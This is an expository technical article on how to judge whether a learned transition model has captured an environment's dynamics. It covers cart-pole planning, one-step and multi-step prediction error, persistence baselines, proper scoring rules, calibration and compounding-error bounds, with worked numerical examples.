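# Measuring whether a learned transition model has captured an environment's dynamics

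## What a learned transition model is and what it is used for

A learned transition model is a function that predicts what an environment will do next from its present state and an action. Engineers have long written such functions by hand from the laws of physics, but a learned one is fitted to recorded experience and is usually a neural network. Robots use these models to plan, and researchers use them to test control software without running the machine it controls. The models are hard to judge because "it has captured the dynamics" can mean several things, and a model can satisfy one while failing another.

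### States, actions and values

The standard small example is a cart on a track with a pole hinged to it. A controller pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole from falling. In Gymnasium's *Cart Pole*, a widely used simulated version, the state $s$ consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. These four numbers contain everything about the past that affects what happens next. The push is the action $a$. Each time step gives a reward $r$ of +1, and the episode ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees from vertical, when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps.

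An observation is what the sensors deliver, which may be less than the full state. Gymnasium's cart-pole delivers all four numbers in the state, but a single photograph shows only the pole's angle and not how fast it is swinging. In *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018) controlled a cart-pole using 64-by-64-pixel images from a fixed camera, and the cart could roll out of view. When an observation leaves out part of the state, the controller has to work from the history of observations and actions.

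The transition distribution $p(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. In the simulated cart-pole, the same push from the same state always has the same result, so one next state has probability 1. On a real cart with slipping wheels, the probability would be spread over several next states.

A policy $\pi$ is a rule that chooses an action in each state. Its value in a state is the expected sum of future rewards when the policy runs from there, with later rewards counting for less:

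$$v^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much less later rewards count than earlier ones. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a reward of 1 per step, a cart-pole policy that survives 50 steps has a value of 39.5, and one that lasts the full 500 steps has a value of 99.3, only about 2.5 times as high.

### Fitting a model to recorded transitions

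To get training data, one lets some policy run in the environment, often a random or half-trained one, and records each transition $(s_n, a_n, s_{n+1})$. Training then adjusts the parameters $\theta$ of a function $f_\theta$ to make the squared error small:

$$\sum_n \left\| s_{n+1} - f_\theta(s_n, a_n) \right\|^2$$

Suppose the time step is 0.02 seconds and a cart at position 0.100 is moving at 0.50 units per second. One step later, it will be at about 0.110. A model that predicts 0.112 is off by 0.002, and training adjusts the weights to reduce that error and the errors on all the other recorded transitions.

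A model can also predict a distribution. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, trained networks that output a mean $\mu_\theta$ and a covariance $\Sigma_\theta$ for the next state, with the loss

$$\sum_n \left[\mu_\theta - s_{n+1}\right]^\top \Sigma_\theta^{-1} \left[\mu_\theta - s_{n+1}\right] + \log\det\Sigma_\theta$$

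where $\mu_\theta$ and $\Sigma_\theta$ both depend on $(s_n, a_n)$. The first term measures each miss against the predicted spread. The second penalises a large spread, because otherwise the network could shrink the first term just by inflating $\Sigma_\theta$. They trained five such networks on resampled copies of the data, so that disagreement among the five would show where data were scarce. A single network gives no such warning: as they point out, its predicted variance takes arbitrary values on inputs unlike its training data. Both losses add up errors over recorded transitions only, which leaves the model's behaviour elsewhere to whatever the network happens to extrapolate.

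### Physical variables, pixels and latent states

*World Model for Robot Learning*, a survey by Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), gives the general form of a model as a distribution over the next $H$ values of a variable $x$, given its present value and a sequence of actions. The survey leaves open what $x$ is. It may be the physical state, an image, a learned vector, or a set of symbolic facts about how objects are related. A model that uses physical variables is compact and anyone can check its predictions, but someone has to measure the variables. Images need only a camera, but a 64-by-64 colour image contains 12,288 numbers, most of which describe the background.

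Many models predict a latent state, a learned internal vector that represents the environment's state. PlaNet, an agent by Hafner and colleagues, has four learned parts. An encoder infers the latent state from past images and actions, a transition model predicts the next latent state, a reward model predicts the reward from the latent state, and an observation model reconstructs the image from it. The observation model only supplies a training signal, and PlaNet plans without generating images.

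*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) also trains without image reconstruction. Its encoder maps each image $o_t$ to a vector $z_t$ of 192 numbers, a predictor computes $\hat z_{t+1}$ from $z_t$ and the action, and the prediction loss is $\|\hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1}\|^2$. With this loss alone, the model can collapse, meaning that the encoder maps every image to the same vector, so the prediction error is zero but the latent state contains no information. To prevent this, *LeWorldModel* adds a second loss term that pushes the vectors, taken over many images, towards a Gaussian distribution with equal spread in every direction.

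The scale of latent errors depends on the encoder, and collapse is the extreme case of this problem. Halving all of an encoder's outputs would cut the squared error to a quarter without adding any information. So if one model has a latent error of 0.01 and another has 0.04, we can't tell from those numbers alone which model is better.

All of these are called "world models". *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a narrow use of the term in reinforcement learning, for a transition function together with a reward predictor, and a much wider use that includes general-purpose simulators. "Transition model" is the safer term for anything that gives the next state from the current state and an action, whatever variables represent the state.

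### Forecasting, evaluating policies, choosing actions

Almost every use of a transition model involves a rollout, in which the model predicts the next state, takes that prediction as its next input, and repeats this for as many steps as the user wants. In an open-loop rollout, the actions are fixed in advance, for example left, left, right. In a closed-loop rollout, a policy or planner chooses each action based on the latest state, for example pushing towards the side a pole is leaning.

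The simplest use is forecasting, in which the model predicts what will happen given the actions. Maes and colleagues did this open-loop for a simulated robot arm handling a cube, starting from three real images. They trained a separate decoder to turn the predicted latent states into pictures, which kept the overall layout of the scene but lost some finer details, such as the angle of the arm's end.

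A model can also estimate how well a policy would perform, which is useful when trials on a real robot are slow or might break something. To estimate $v^\pi(s)$, one starts the model in state $s$, lets the policy choose actions from the predicted states, adds up the discounted rewards, and averages the totals over many rollouts. This evaluation is closed-loop inside the model. It is more demanding than a forecast because a wrong predicted state can lead the policy to an action it would never have taken in reality. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, remark that many models look strong open-loop but degrade sharply once a policy acts on their predictions.

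A learned transition model can also be used to choose actions. One can train a policy on rollouts from the model and then run the policy alone, or keep the model and use it to search for a good plan at every decision. PlaNet searches at every decision and has no policy network.

### One planner, step by step

The usual search procedure is the cross-entropy method. With the settings Hafner and colleagues used, it goes as follows.

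1. For each of the next 12 time steps, set up a Gaussian distribution over actions with mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Draw 1,000 action sequences from these Gaussians.
3. Roll out every sequence in the model from the current state and add up the predicted rewards.
4. Keep the 100 sequences with the highest totals, and refit the means and variances to them.
5. After ten rounds of steps 2 to 4, execute the mean action for the current time step, take in the new observation, and begin again from step 1.

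That comes to 120,000 one-step predictions for a single decision. Each rollout is open-loop, but the overall procedure is closed-loop because a new observation arrives before each plan. Control engineers call this model-predictive control.

A toy example without gravity or velocity shows how the refitting works and which model errors replanning can correct. A push of size $a$ reduces the pole's lean by $0.10a$ radians according to the model, but by only $0.05a$ in reality. The pole leans by 0.06. Five sampled pushes of −1.2, −0.3, 0.4, 0.9 and 1.6 give predicted leans of 0.18, 0.09, 0.02, −0.03 and −0.10. The Gaussian refitted to the best two pushes, 0.4 and 0.9, has mean 0.65 and standard deviation 0.25. Further rounds close in on 0.6, the push that would bring the pole upright if the model were right. In reality, that push reduces the lean only to 0.03. A controller that follows the original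 plan without replanning would now stop pushing. One that replans starts from the observed 0.03, pushes by 0.3 to reach 0.015, and keeps halving the lean, so the pole still comes upright even though the model overestimates the effect of every push by a factor of two. But if the true effect were $0.25a$, each correction would overshoot and leave the pole leaning the other way, one and a half times as far as before.

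The method is still used, with variations. In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), a robot must reach the situation shown in a goal image. Each plan is scored by the distance between the predicted final latent state and the encoded goal, so the choice of plan depends on both the encoder and the transition model. *RoboJEPA* (2026) and *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) also search for actions whose predicted outcome is close to an encoded goal image. Planners also differ in how long they act before taking a new observation. *V-JEPA 2* executes one action and replans. The planner in *Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?* (2026) draws 300 candidates and keeps 30 in each of 30 rounds, then executes the entire plan, which covers 25 environment steps, before it takes a new observation. Executing the whole plan requires a model that stays accurate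 for longer. The sampling takes a lot of computation, and *Model-Predictive Control via Cross-Entropy and Gradient-Based Optimization* (2020) criticizes it for ignoring the gradients that a neural-network model could supply to guide the search.

Control scores also reflect the planner's own limits, which makes them harder to interpret. Hafner and colleagues estimated a ceiling by running the same search with the real simulator in place of the learned model. On cart-pole swing-up, the simulator scored 850 and the learned model 821, so the model's errors seem to have lowered the score only slightly. The gap was wider on a task that involved spinning an object with a finger, where the simulator scored 825 and the learned model 700. On a running task, the learned model scored slightly higher than the simulator, 662 against 656. The learned model can hardly be more accurate than the simulator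 that produced its data, so such a small difference probably reflects chance or the short planning horizon.

### Three meanings of "captured the dynamics"

A claim that a model has captured the dynamics of the cart-pole may mean only that it predicts well on data like its training data. A model can do that without learning how actions affect the next state. Suppose all the recordings come from one competent policy that always pushes towards the side the pole leans to. The lean and the push then go together in every recorded transition, so a model could predict the next state from the lean alone and ignore the action. Its error would be low on new recordings from the same policy, but it would give a planner the same forecast for a push to the left and a push to the right.

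A much stronger reading is that the model has the environment's true states and laws. Its internal variables would then correspond to position, angle and their velocities, and its update rule would agree with the equations of motion, even at angles absent from the recordings. Maes and colleagues tested part of this with probes, small models trained to read a physical quantity off the latent state. On a task that involved pushing a block to a target position, they compared LeWorldModel with DINO-WM, which uses an image encoder pretrained on about 124 million images. A linear probe recovered the block's angle better from DINO-WM's latent state (a correlation of 0.979 with the true angle, against 0.902), yet LeWorldModel had the higher success rate in planning. Better recovery of the angle therefore need not mean better planning. The probes also test only whether the encoding contains the state,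 not whether the predictor updates it correctly, so they do not show whether either model learned the laws of motion.

In the remaining sense, a model has captured the dynamics if it leads to good decisions. The toy planner met that standard with a push strength that was wrong by half, so a model can meet it without learning the true laws. Accurate prediction does not guarantee good decisions either, because a model can predict well and still perform poorly when used for control. Yu and colleagues conclude that evidence about a model has to match its intended use: visual quality is a fair test of a video generator but weak evidence that a robot can plan with it. Their conclusion does not settle how far a good score of one kind is evidence for the others.

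The common measures divide roughly along these lines. One-step error, multi-step error and visual quality mostly test prediction on familiar data. Long-run statistics test whether a long rollout keeps the environment's typical behaviour after exact prediction is no longer feasible. Probes and recovered equations give evidence about whether the model has captured the true states and laws. Tests with untried actions are relevant to both laws and decisions, because a model with the right laws must pass them and a planner relies on the model's predictions for such actions. Three other measures test decisions: value error, the ranking of policies, and the real outcome of plans made in the model.

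## One-step error

The most common score for a transition model is its one-step error. One starts from a true state, applies the action that was really taken, and compares the predicted next state with the one that followed. The reported number is an average of such comparisons over a test distribution $D$, in practice a set of recorded transitions that played no part in training:

$$E_D(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim D}\left[d\big(f(s,a),\, s'\big)\right]$$

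Someone has to choose the discrepancy $d$, the variables that make up the state, and $D$ itself, and each choice can change which of two models looks better. If $d$ is the squared distance $\|f(s,a)-s'\|^2$, the average is the mean squared error. For a model that predicts a distribution $p_\theta$, the usual score is the negative log-likelihood:

$$\mathrm{NLL}_D = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim D}\left[\log p_\theta(s' \mid s,a)\right]$$

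If $p_\theta$ is a Gaussian with the same fixed variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, the negative log-likelihood equals the mean squared error divided by $2\sigma^2$, plus a constant, so both measures rank models in the same order. The rankings can differ once the model can vary its spread or predict several separate outcomes.

### Units, variables and test data

Changing the units of a state variable can change which model has the lower summed squared error. Suppose one cart-pole model misses the cart's position by 0.002 metres and the pole's angle by 0.01 radians, and a second misses them by 0.004 metres and 0.005 radians. In metres and radians, the summed squared errors are 0.000104 and 0.000041, so the second model has the lower error. With position in centimetres, they are 0.040 and 0.160, so the first model's error is about a quarter of the second's.

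The negative log-likelihood also depends on units, though less harmfully. Switching one position variable from metres to centimetres divides every probability density by 100 and so adds $\log 100 \approx 4.6$ to every model's score, which leaves the differences between models alone. To get a readable number, Kégl, Hurtado and Thomas (2021), in *Model-based micro-data reinforcement learning*, divided each model's likelihood by that of a plain Gaussian that ignores the state and the action. For squared error, they preferred the explained variance

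$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\|f(s,a)-s'\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\|s'-\bar s'\|^2}$$

where $\bar s'$ is the average next state. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that always predicts the average scores 0. They computed it for each variable separately and then averaged, so that no variable dominates because of its units.

Their results also show how much the test data matter. In Acrobot, a simulated two-link pendulum with a motor at the joint between the links, a linear model had an $R^2$ of 0.976 when trained and tested on transitions from a random policy, but only 0.683 when trained and tested on transitions from a simple planner. A random policy seldom swings the links high, which presumably keeps it away from the harder part of the dynamics.

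### Errors in latent space

Rescaling the error would easily correct for an encoder's arbitrary scale, but not for differences in what information encoders keep. If an encoder kept only the cart and discarded the pole, its states would be easier to predict, and the rescaled error would not reveal that the pole was missing.

In the extreme case, a collapsed encoder maps every observation to the same latent state, which is easy to predict but carries no information about the environment. Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, removed the loss term that prevents collapse from LeWorldModel. Compared with the healthy models, latent error fell by more than four orders of magnitude, to about 0.000002, while planning success on four tasks fell from 92% to 2%, 88% to 40%, 55.6% to 18% and 74% to 48%. They measured the error after five model steps, but a constant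 latent state is equally easy to predict after one. Most of the success rates come from a single run of 50 episodes, so only the large drops are meaningful.

One way around the problem is to translate latent predictions back into physical variables. Cheung and He (2026), in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, trained a decoder to recover the true state from encodings of real images, then froze it. Decoding the real next image's encoding gives an error $E_{\text{repr}}$ that does not depend on the predictor, while decoding the predicted latent state gives $E_{\text{pred}}$. The difference, $E_{\text{excess}} = E_{\text{pred}} - E_{\text{repr}}$, is the error the predictor adds. They divided each squared error by the variance of the corresponding physical variable.

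For LeWorldModel on a block-pushing task, $E_{\text{repr}}$ was 0.00260 and $E_{\text{pred}}$ was 0.00334. On a task in which a robot arm moves a cube, they were 0.24421 and 0.24492. $E_{\text{pred}}$ is over 70 times higher on the second task, but the error added by the predictor, $E_{\text{excess}}$, is about 0.0007 on both. The two predictors may still differ in quality, because the second decoder recovers the cube's state so poorly that its error would barely reflect the predictor's mistakes. Both $E_{\text{repr}}$ and $E_{\text{excess}}$ need reporting, since a collapsed model would have an $E_{\text{excess}}$ of zero but an $E_{\text{repr}}$ of about 1, the same as guessing the average every time.

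The decoder was trained on encodings of real images, so it may decode predicted encodings inaccurately. Cheung and He compared the decoder-based error with the distance between predicted and true latent states. Across fifteen saved versions of the block-pushing model, the averages of the two measures had a correlation of 0.85, but on individual transitions the correlation was close to zero. The method is therefore safer for comparing averages than for finding which transitions a model gets wrong.

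### The frozen-world baseline

Even in physical units, an error may be small only because little changes in one time step. The cart in the earlier training example moves only 0.01 units per step. If the recorded positions have a variance of 1, predicting that the cart stays still gives an $R^2$ of 0.9999. A model that misses by 0.02 still has an $R^2$ of 0.9996, though its squared error is four times as large.

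The natural remedy is to divide by the error of that assumption:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\|f(s,a)-s'\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\|s-s'\|^2}$$

A ratio below 1 means the model has less error than a prediction that nothing changes. Weather forecasters have long used the same comparison, which they call persistence. Surazhsky, Elovici and Brafman (2026) arrived at it in *Persistence Floors* through their own navigation model, which explained 97.94% of the variance in the next latent state. Copying the previous latent state explained 99.62%. The model left 2.06% of the variance unexplained and copying left 0.38%, so the model's squared error was 5.4 times that of copying.

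The ratio also removes an ambiguity in $R^2$. DINO-WM represents an image as a grid of patches, each described by several hundred numbers, and $R^2$ depends on whether the variance is measured around the average of each number or the average of each patch. For the same predictions from an untrained DINO-WM predictor, Surazhsky and colleagues got an $R^2$ of −0.57 the first way and +0.54 the second. The ratio to the copier's error was about 29 either way, because the variance cancels. The trained DINO-WM models beat copying comfortably. Another released model, JEPA-WM, did worse than copying when it predicted the encoded position of an agent on a task called Wall, with an $R^2$ of 0.956 against the copier's 0.979, although a fault in the test code for that task remains possible. Surazhsky and colleagues also found that 11 of 14 recent papers that reported a prediction score gave no trivial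 baseline.

Comparing a model's error with that of a frozen world, which assumes no motion, can also reveal faults in the testing procedure. Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, ran the released LeWorldModel weights on a task where an agent moves between two rooms. When pixel values were only scaled to between 0 and 1, the model's error was 5.1 times that of a frozen world. With the pixel normalisation used in training, which no released configuration file mentioned, the ratio was 0.410. The raw latent error alone might not have raised suspicion, but a trained model doing five times worse than a frozen world clearly shows that something is wrong.

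Beating the no-change baseline is a modest achievement. A stricter baseline assumes that everything keeps its present velocity. Cheung and He found that LeWorldModel easily beat both baselines on the pushing and two-room tasks. It lost to both on the cube task, but nearly all of its error there came from the decoder, while the baselines used the true states. The ratio between the model's error and the no-change baseline's error also can't be used to compare encoders. If an encoder adds a step counter to the latent state, the baseline always gets the counter wrong and the model gets it right, so the ratio improves even though the model has learned nothing more about the environment.

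Comparison with the baseline also can't distinguish a model that has learned nothing from one that has learned the average of many outcomes. A model that predicts the average can have a lower squared error than a perfect model.

### A coin that squared error misjudges

Suppose the next state is +1 or −1 with equal probability, whatever the action. A model that always predicts 0, a state that never occurs, has a squared error of 1 every time. A second model has learned the exact distribution and predicts by sampling from it. Its sample matches the outcome half the time and otherwise misses by 2, for a squared error of 4. Its expected squared error is therefore 2, twice that of the model that always predicts 0.

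The general rule is an identity that *REFINE* (2026) uses in its analysis of collapsed representations. The expected squared error of a constant prediction $c$ is

$$\mathbb{E}(c - s')^2 = (c - \mu)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(s')$$

where $\mu$ is the mean. The best constant is therefore the mean, whether or not the mean is a possible state. An independent sample from the true distribution has an expected squared error of $2\,\mathrm{Var}(s')$, because the sample and the outcome each contribute the variance once. A network trained on squared error will learn to predict 0 for the coin. For a pole balanced exactly upright, it will learn that the pole stays up, if the recorded poles fell left and right equally often.

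Predicting the average of the possible outcomes can produce a large error even when the environment is deterministic. Acrobot's dynamics are deterministic, but Kégl and colleagues also ran it with angles recorded between −π and π. When a link crosses the boundary, its recorded angle jumps from one end of that range to the other. Slight uncertainty about which side the link will be on therefore leaves two possible values, one near −π and one near π. Their average is near 0, half a turn from the link's actual position.

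### Proper scoring rules

The problem comes from scoring a distribution by a single draw from it. A scoring rule avoids this by assigning a number $S(P, y)$ to the whole predicted distribution $P$ and the outcome $y$, where lower is better. The rule is proper if, when outcomes follow a distribution $Q$, no prediction has a lower expected score than $Q$. It is strictly proper if every other prediction has a higher expected score. Under a proper rule, a model can't get a better expected score than $Q$ by hedging, as the model that predicts 0 did.

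The log score, $-\log P(y)$, is strictly proper, and its average is the negative log-likelihood given above. For continuous states, a density replaces the probability. In the coin example, the correct distribution scores $-\log\tfrac12 = 0.69$ every time. A model that gives +1 a probability of 0.9 scores 0.11 on half the outcomes and 2.30 on the other half, an average of 1.20. The model that is certain of 0 gives both possible outcomes probability zero, so its score is infinite.

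Many generative models can draw samples but can't supply a probability. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) still works for them, at least for one variable at a time. With $F$ the predicted cumulative distribution,

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F, y) = \int \big(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le x\}\big)^2 dx = \mathbb{E}|X - y| - \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}|X - X'|$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are independent samples from the prediction. The first term alone would repeat the old mistake with absolute errors. The second gives credit for the spread among the samples. On the coin, the correct distribution has $\mathbb{E}|X-y| = 1$ and $\mathbb{E}|X-X'| = 1$, so it scores 0.5. For a single certain prediction the second term vanishes and the CRPS is just the absolute error, so predicting 0 scores 1. The correct distribution now wins.

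A single outcome to which the model gave almost no probability can dominate an average log score, so Kégl and colleagues capped the penalty and reported the share of such outcomes separately. The CRPS avoids this problem, but it emphasises distance at the expense of probability. Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, objects that it favours outcomes near the middle of the forecast even when the forecast gives them little chance. The coin example shows a mild form of this, because an outcome of 0, which the forecast had ruled out, would still score 0.5, the same as +1 or −1. Du also points out that two strictly proper scores can rank imperfect forecasts differently, although both rank the true distribution best. No learned model reaches the true distribution, so the choice of score can affect which model ranks higher.

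A score that is proper but not strictly proper gives a weaker guarantee, because a wrong distribution can score as well as the true one. Chua and colleagues minimised squared error relative to the predicted variance, plus the log of that variance. This loss has the form of the Dawid–Sebastiani score, which *Predictive Inference Based on Markov Chain Monte Carlo Output* (2016) lists as proper but not strictly proper. The score depends only on the prediction's mean and variance, so on the coin, the true distribution and a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 both score 1, although the Gaussian puts most of its probability between the two possible outcomes.

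### Calibration, and three networks compared

A predictive distribution is calibrated if its probabilities match the observed frequencies. Over many transitions, the true next value should fall below the model's 10% quantile 10% of the time, below its median half the time, and so on. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between the predicted and observed frequencies, so 0 is ideal. If 90% intervals contain the outcome only 60% of the time, the model is overconfident, and a planner that relies on its uncertainty estimates will take actions that are riskier than predicted.

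Calibration is not enough on its own. If the coin is changed so that a push to the right always gives +1 and a push to the left always gives −1, and the recordings contain equal numbers of each, a model that ignores the action and always predicts even odds is perfectly calibrated over those recordings. Its log score is 0.69, while a model that uses the action scores 0. *Easy Uncertainty Quantification (EasyUQ)* (2022) states the usual principle as maximising sharpness, the concentration of the forecast, subject to calibration. Strictly proper scores assess calibration and sharpness together, while a calibration test helps identify what kind of mistake a model makes.

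In the Acrobot experiments with jumping angles, Kégl and colleagues directly compared networks that predict one Gaussian of fixed width, one Gaussian whose width varies with the state, or a mixture of ten Gaussians, which can represent two separate outcomes. They then used each type of network to learn and plan in the simulator. The last column gives the reward each type eventually reached, on a scale where a random policy is 0% and the same planner with the true dynamics is 100%.

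| Network's prediction | $R^2$, random data | Likelihood ratio, random data | $R^2$, planner data | Likelihood ratio, planner data | Calibration gap, planner data | Reward reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Gaussian, fixed width | 0.983 | 54 | 0.957 | 25 | 0.193 | 61% |
| One Gaussian, varying width | 0.978 | 424 | 0.568 | 120 | 0.047 | 73% |
| Ten Gaussians | 0.978 | 410 | 0.957 | 143 | 0.062 | 96% |

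On the random data, $R^2$ ranks the worst controller first. The likelihood ratio ranks that network last but can't separate the other two. On the planner's data, $R^2$ rates the best and worst controllers equally, and the best-calibrated network reaches only 73%. Only the likelihood ratio on the planner's data puts the three in the right order. This agrees with the coin example, but getting the right order required both a proper score and a demanding test set, and the evidence covers only three networks on one simulated system. When the same researchers replaced the angles with their sines and cosines, which don't jump, deterministic predictions worked as well as probabilistic ones.

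### What the average leaves out

Averaging any one-step score, including a proper score, weights each kind of transition by how often it occurs in the test data. Suppose a robot arm touches an object in one of every 1,000 recorded transitions. Model A has a squared error of 0.0001 in free motion and 0.05 at contact, while model B has 0.0002 in both. A's average is 0.00015 and B's is 0.0002, so A scores better, even though its error is 250 times B's at contact, where the robot does its work. If a planner then seeks out contact, so that contact makes up a fifth of transitions, A's average rises to about 0.010 and B's stays at 0.0002.

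An average does limit how common large errors can be. If the mean is 0.00015, at most 0.3% of the test transitions can have an error of 0.05 or more, since a larger share would by itself push the mean higher. But that 0.3% may well include every contact. Reporting errors separately for contact and free motion, or for common and rare states, would reveal large errors that the average hides. Cheung and He did this for block pushing by dividing the workspace into an 8-by-8 grid and counting how often the block appeared in each cell. Where the training data were sparse, the model predicted the block's position less accurately and planning was less successful.

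Splitting up the test set helps only with transitions it contains, and held-out data from the same source have the same gaps as the training data. For example, a competent cart-pole policy might never let the pole lean more than 5 degrees. Gravity turns the pole in proportion to $\sin\theta$. A model that uses $\theta$ instead is wrong by only about 0.1% at 5 degrees, so no realistic held-out set from that policy would distinguish the model from the true dynamics. At 90 degrees the model overstates gravity's effect by 57%, which would matter for swinging the pole up from below.

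*AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on new goals in familiar environments. The individual positions and actions were all within the range of the training data, but many of their combinations were rare. On tasks that involved contact with objects, prediction error often rose by one to three orders of magnitude, even for models that received the true state instead of images. Collecting data for every combination is unrealistic in most control problems, so a good held-out score usually doesn't show whether a model will be accurate on the rare ones.

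### When a low one-step error is enough

A model that clearly beats the frozen-world and constant-velocity baselines on held-out data, in variables people can check, has learned something about how the recorded states change. If it also scores well under a proper scoring rule, it has learned something about their uncertainty. This may be enough for forecasting one step ahead under the policy that produced the data. Cheung and He add a simple check that the model uses the action. Swapping in an action from another transition multiplied the error by 29 on block pushing, but by only 2 on the cube task. This check shows that the action affects the prediction, but not that predictions for other actions are right.

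To go further, the error has to be small wherever the model will be used. Let $D'$ be the distribution of states and actions that a new policy or planner visits. If no state-action pair is more than $C$ times as common under $D'$ as under $D$, then

$$E_{D'}(f) \le C\, E_D(f)$$

In the contact example, $C$ is 200. If the test distribution never includes a pair, $C$ is infinite and so is the bound. Full coverage keeps $C$ finite, but the bound is useful only if $C$ is also small.

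An even stronger condition is a uniform bound, which requires the model's probability of any set of next states to be within $\varepsilon$ of the true probability for every state and action. Over $H$ steps under the same policy, the probability of any event then differs by at most $H\varepsilon$, because each step adds at most $\varepsilon$ to the chance that the model and the environment diverge. Similar arguments give bounds on a policy's value. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the bound $H\varepsilon$ is 0.012 over PlaNet's 12-step horizon and 0.5 over a full 500-step cart-pole episode. Test data can't establish the uniform bound for states they don't contain without further assumptions, such as that neither the model nor the environment changes abruptly between tested points.

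Deterministic models need a different argument, because a prediction that is off by a millimetre gives the actual outcome zero probability. The effect of such an error depends on whether the dynamics shrink or enlarge it on later steps. This can matter even over a horizon of five steps: *How Latent Transition Geometry Matters for Planning in World Models* (2026) compared models on 300 candidate action sequences per starting state and found that models with similar one-step errors could have very different losses from choosing the wrong sequence. In the Acrobot experiments, a network's $R^2$ after ten steps predicted its success at control better than the other scores on recorded data.

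## Multi-step error

The ten-step score that best predicted control in the Acrobot experiments measures multi-step error. One rolls the model out from a true state and compares the outcome with what the environment did over the same number of steps. Let $T$ be the environment's transition function, deterministic for now, and let $a_0, \dots, a_{H-1}$ be a fixed sequence of actions. Then

$$s_{h+1} = T(s_h, a_h), \qquad \hat s_{h+1} = f(\hat s_h, a_h), \qquad \hat s_0 = s_0$$

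and the error at horizon $H$ is $e_H = \|\hat s_H - s_H\|$. One normally averages it over many starting states and action sequences. At $H = 1$ it is the one-step error. In the closed-loop version, the actions can drift apart along with the states.

### New error and carried error

Adding and subtracting $f(s_h, a_h)$ splits the error after each step into two parts:

$$\hat s_{h+1} - s_{h+1} = \underbrace{f(\hat s_h, a_h) - f(s_h, a_h)}_{\text{carried}} + \underbrace{f(s_h, a_h) - T(s_h, a_h)}_{\text{new}}$$

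At each step of a multi-step prediction, the model adds new error and carries forward error from earlier steps. The new error is the model's one-step error at the true state, which can be measured directly on held-out data. The carried error depends on how the model responds to an input that is already slightly wrong. One-step tests always start from true states, so they give no information about the carried error.

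The error carried from one step to the next can be large because a rollout may reach states that the training data never contained. For example, a predicted video-game frame might show two balls where the game has one. Asadi, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model*, call an input that can't occur in the environment a "fake" input. A one-step model isn't trained on such inputs, so its next prediction may be much worse than its held-out score suggests. That prediction then becomes an input too. Researchers call this process compounding error.

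The arithmetic is easiest in a system with one state variable, $x' = ax + u$, where $u$ is the action. Suppose a model has learned this rule exactly, except that it always predicts 0.001 too much. Its one-step error is 0.001 in every state and for every value of $a$. In a rollout with fixed actions, the carried error is $a$ times the previous error, so

$$e_{h+1} = a\,e_h + 0.001, \qquad e_H = 0.001\,\frac{a^H - 1}{a - 1}$$

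or simply $0.001H$ when $a = 1$. The table shows the error after 50 steps, first with fixed actions and then with the feedback policy $u = -0.5x$.

| $a$ | Fixed actions | Policy $u = -0.5x$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.010 | 0.0017 |
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.0020 |
| 1.1 | 1.16 | 0.0025 |

With $a = 0.9$ and fixed actions, the old error shrinks by a tenth at every step, and the total stops growing once that tenth equals the 0.001 added each step. With $a = 1$, the errors add up. With $a = 1.1$, old errors grow by a tenth per step, and the total ends up more than a thousand times the one-step error.

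Feedback changes the error because the policy responds to the predicted state. The environment now follows $x' = (a - 0.5)x$ and the model follows the same rule plus 0.001, so $a - 0.5$ replaces $a$ in the recursion. For $a = 1.1$, the error drops from 1.16 to 0.0025 without any change to the model. A policy can also increase the error. In the system with $a = 0.9$, the policy $u = 0.2x$ raises the factor from 0.9 to 1.1 and the error from 0.01 to 1.16. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives an error bound with a factor that depends jointly on the policy and the transition model.

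### A general bound, and why it is loose

For nonlinear models, a Lipschitz constant plays the role of $a$. A model has Lipschitz constant $K$ if, under the same action, two states a distance $d$ apart never lead to predictions more than $Kd$ apart. The carried error is then at most $K e_h$. If the new error is never more than $\varepsilon$, it follows that

$$e_{h+1} \le K e_h + \varepsilon, \qquad e_H \le \varepsilon\left(1 + K + K^2 + \dots + K^{H-1}\right)$$

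In the linear example with fixed actions, the error equals this bound exactly. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) proves a version for random transitions and a fixed action sequence, with error measured by the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance one has to move probability to turn one distribution into another. It also shows that $K$ can be the smaller of the model's constant and the environment's. The environment's constant works because one can split the error differently, measuring the new error at the predicted state and propagating the earlier error through the true dynamics. But the one-step error then has to be small at predicted states as well, where held-out data are least informative.

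Several recent papers, including *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026), use this bound to argue for training latent models over more than one step. However, the bound is usually far larger than the actual error. $K$ describes the worst state and the worst direction, and the bound assumes that every error meets both at every step. For example, suppose the system is $x' = 0.5x + y$ and $y' = 0.5y$, and a model always predicts $y$ too high by 0.001. One step can multiply a discrepancy by up to 1.21, so $K = 1.21$ and the bound after 50 steps is about 59. The actual error settles at 0.0045 because, although a discrepancy in $y$ carries over into $x$, both then halve at every step.

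The bound also doesn't account for errors cancelling out. In the system with $a = 1$, an error of +0.001 at every step adds up to 0.05 over 50 steps. If the sign were random at each step, the typical total would be about 0.007.

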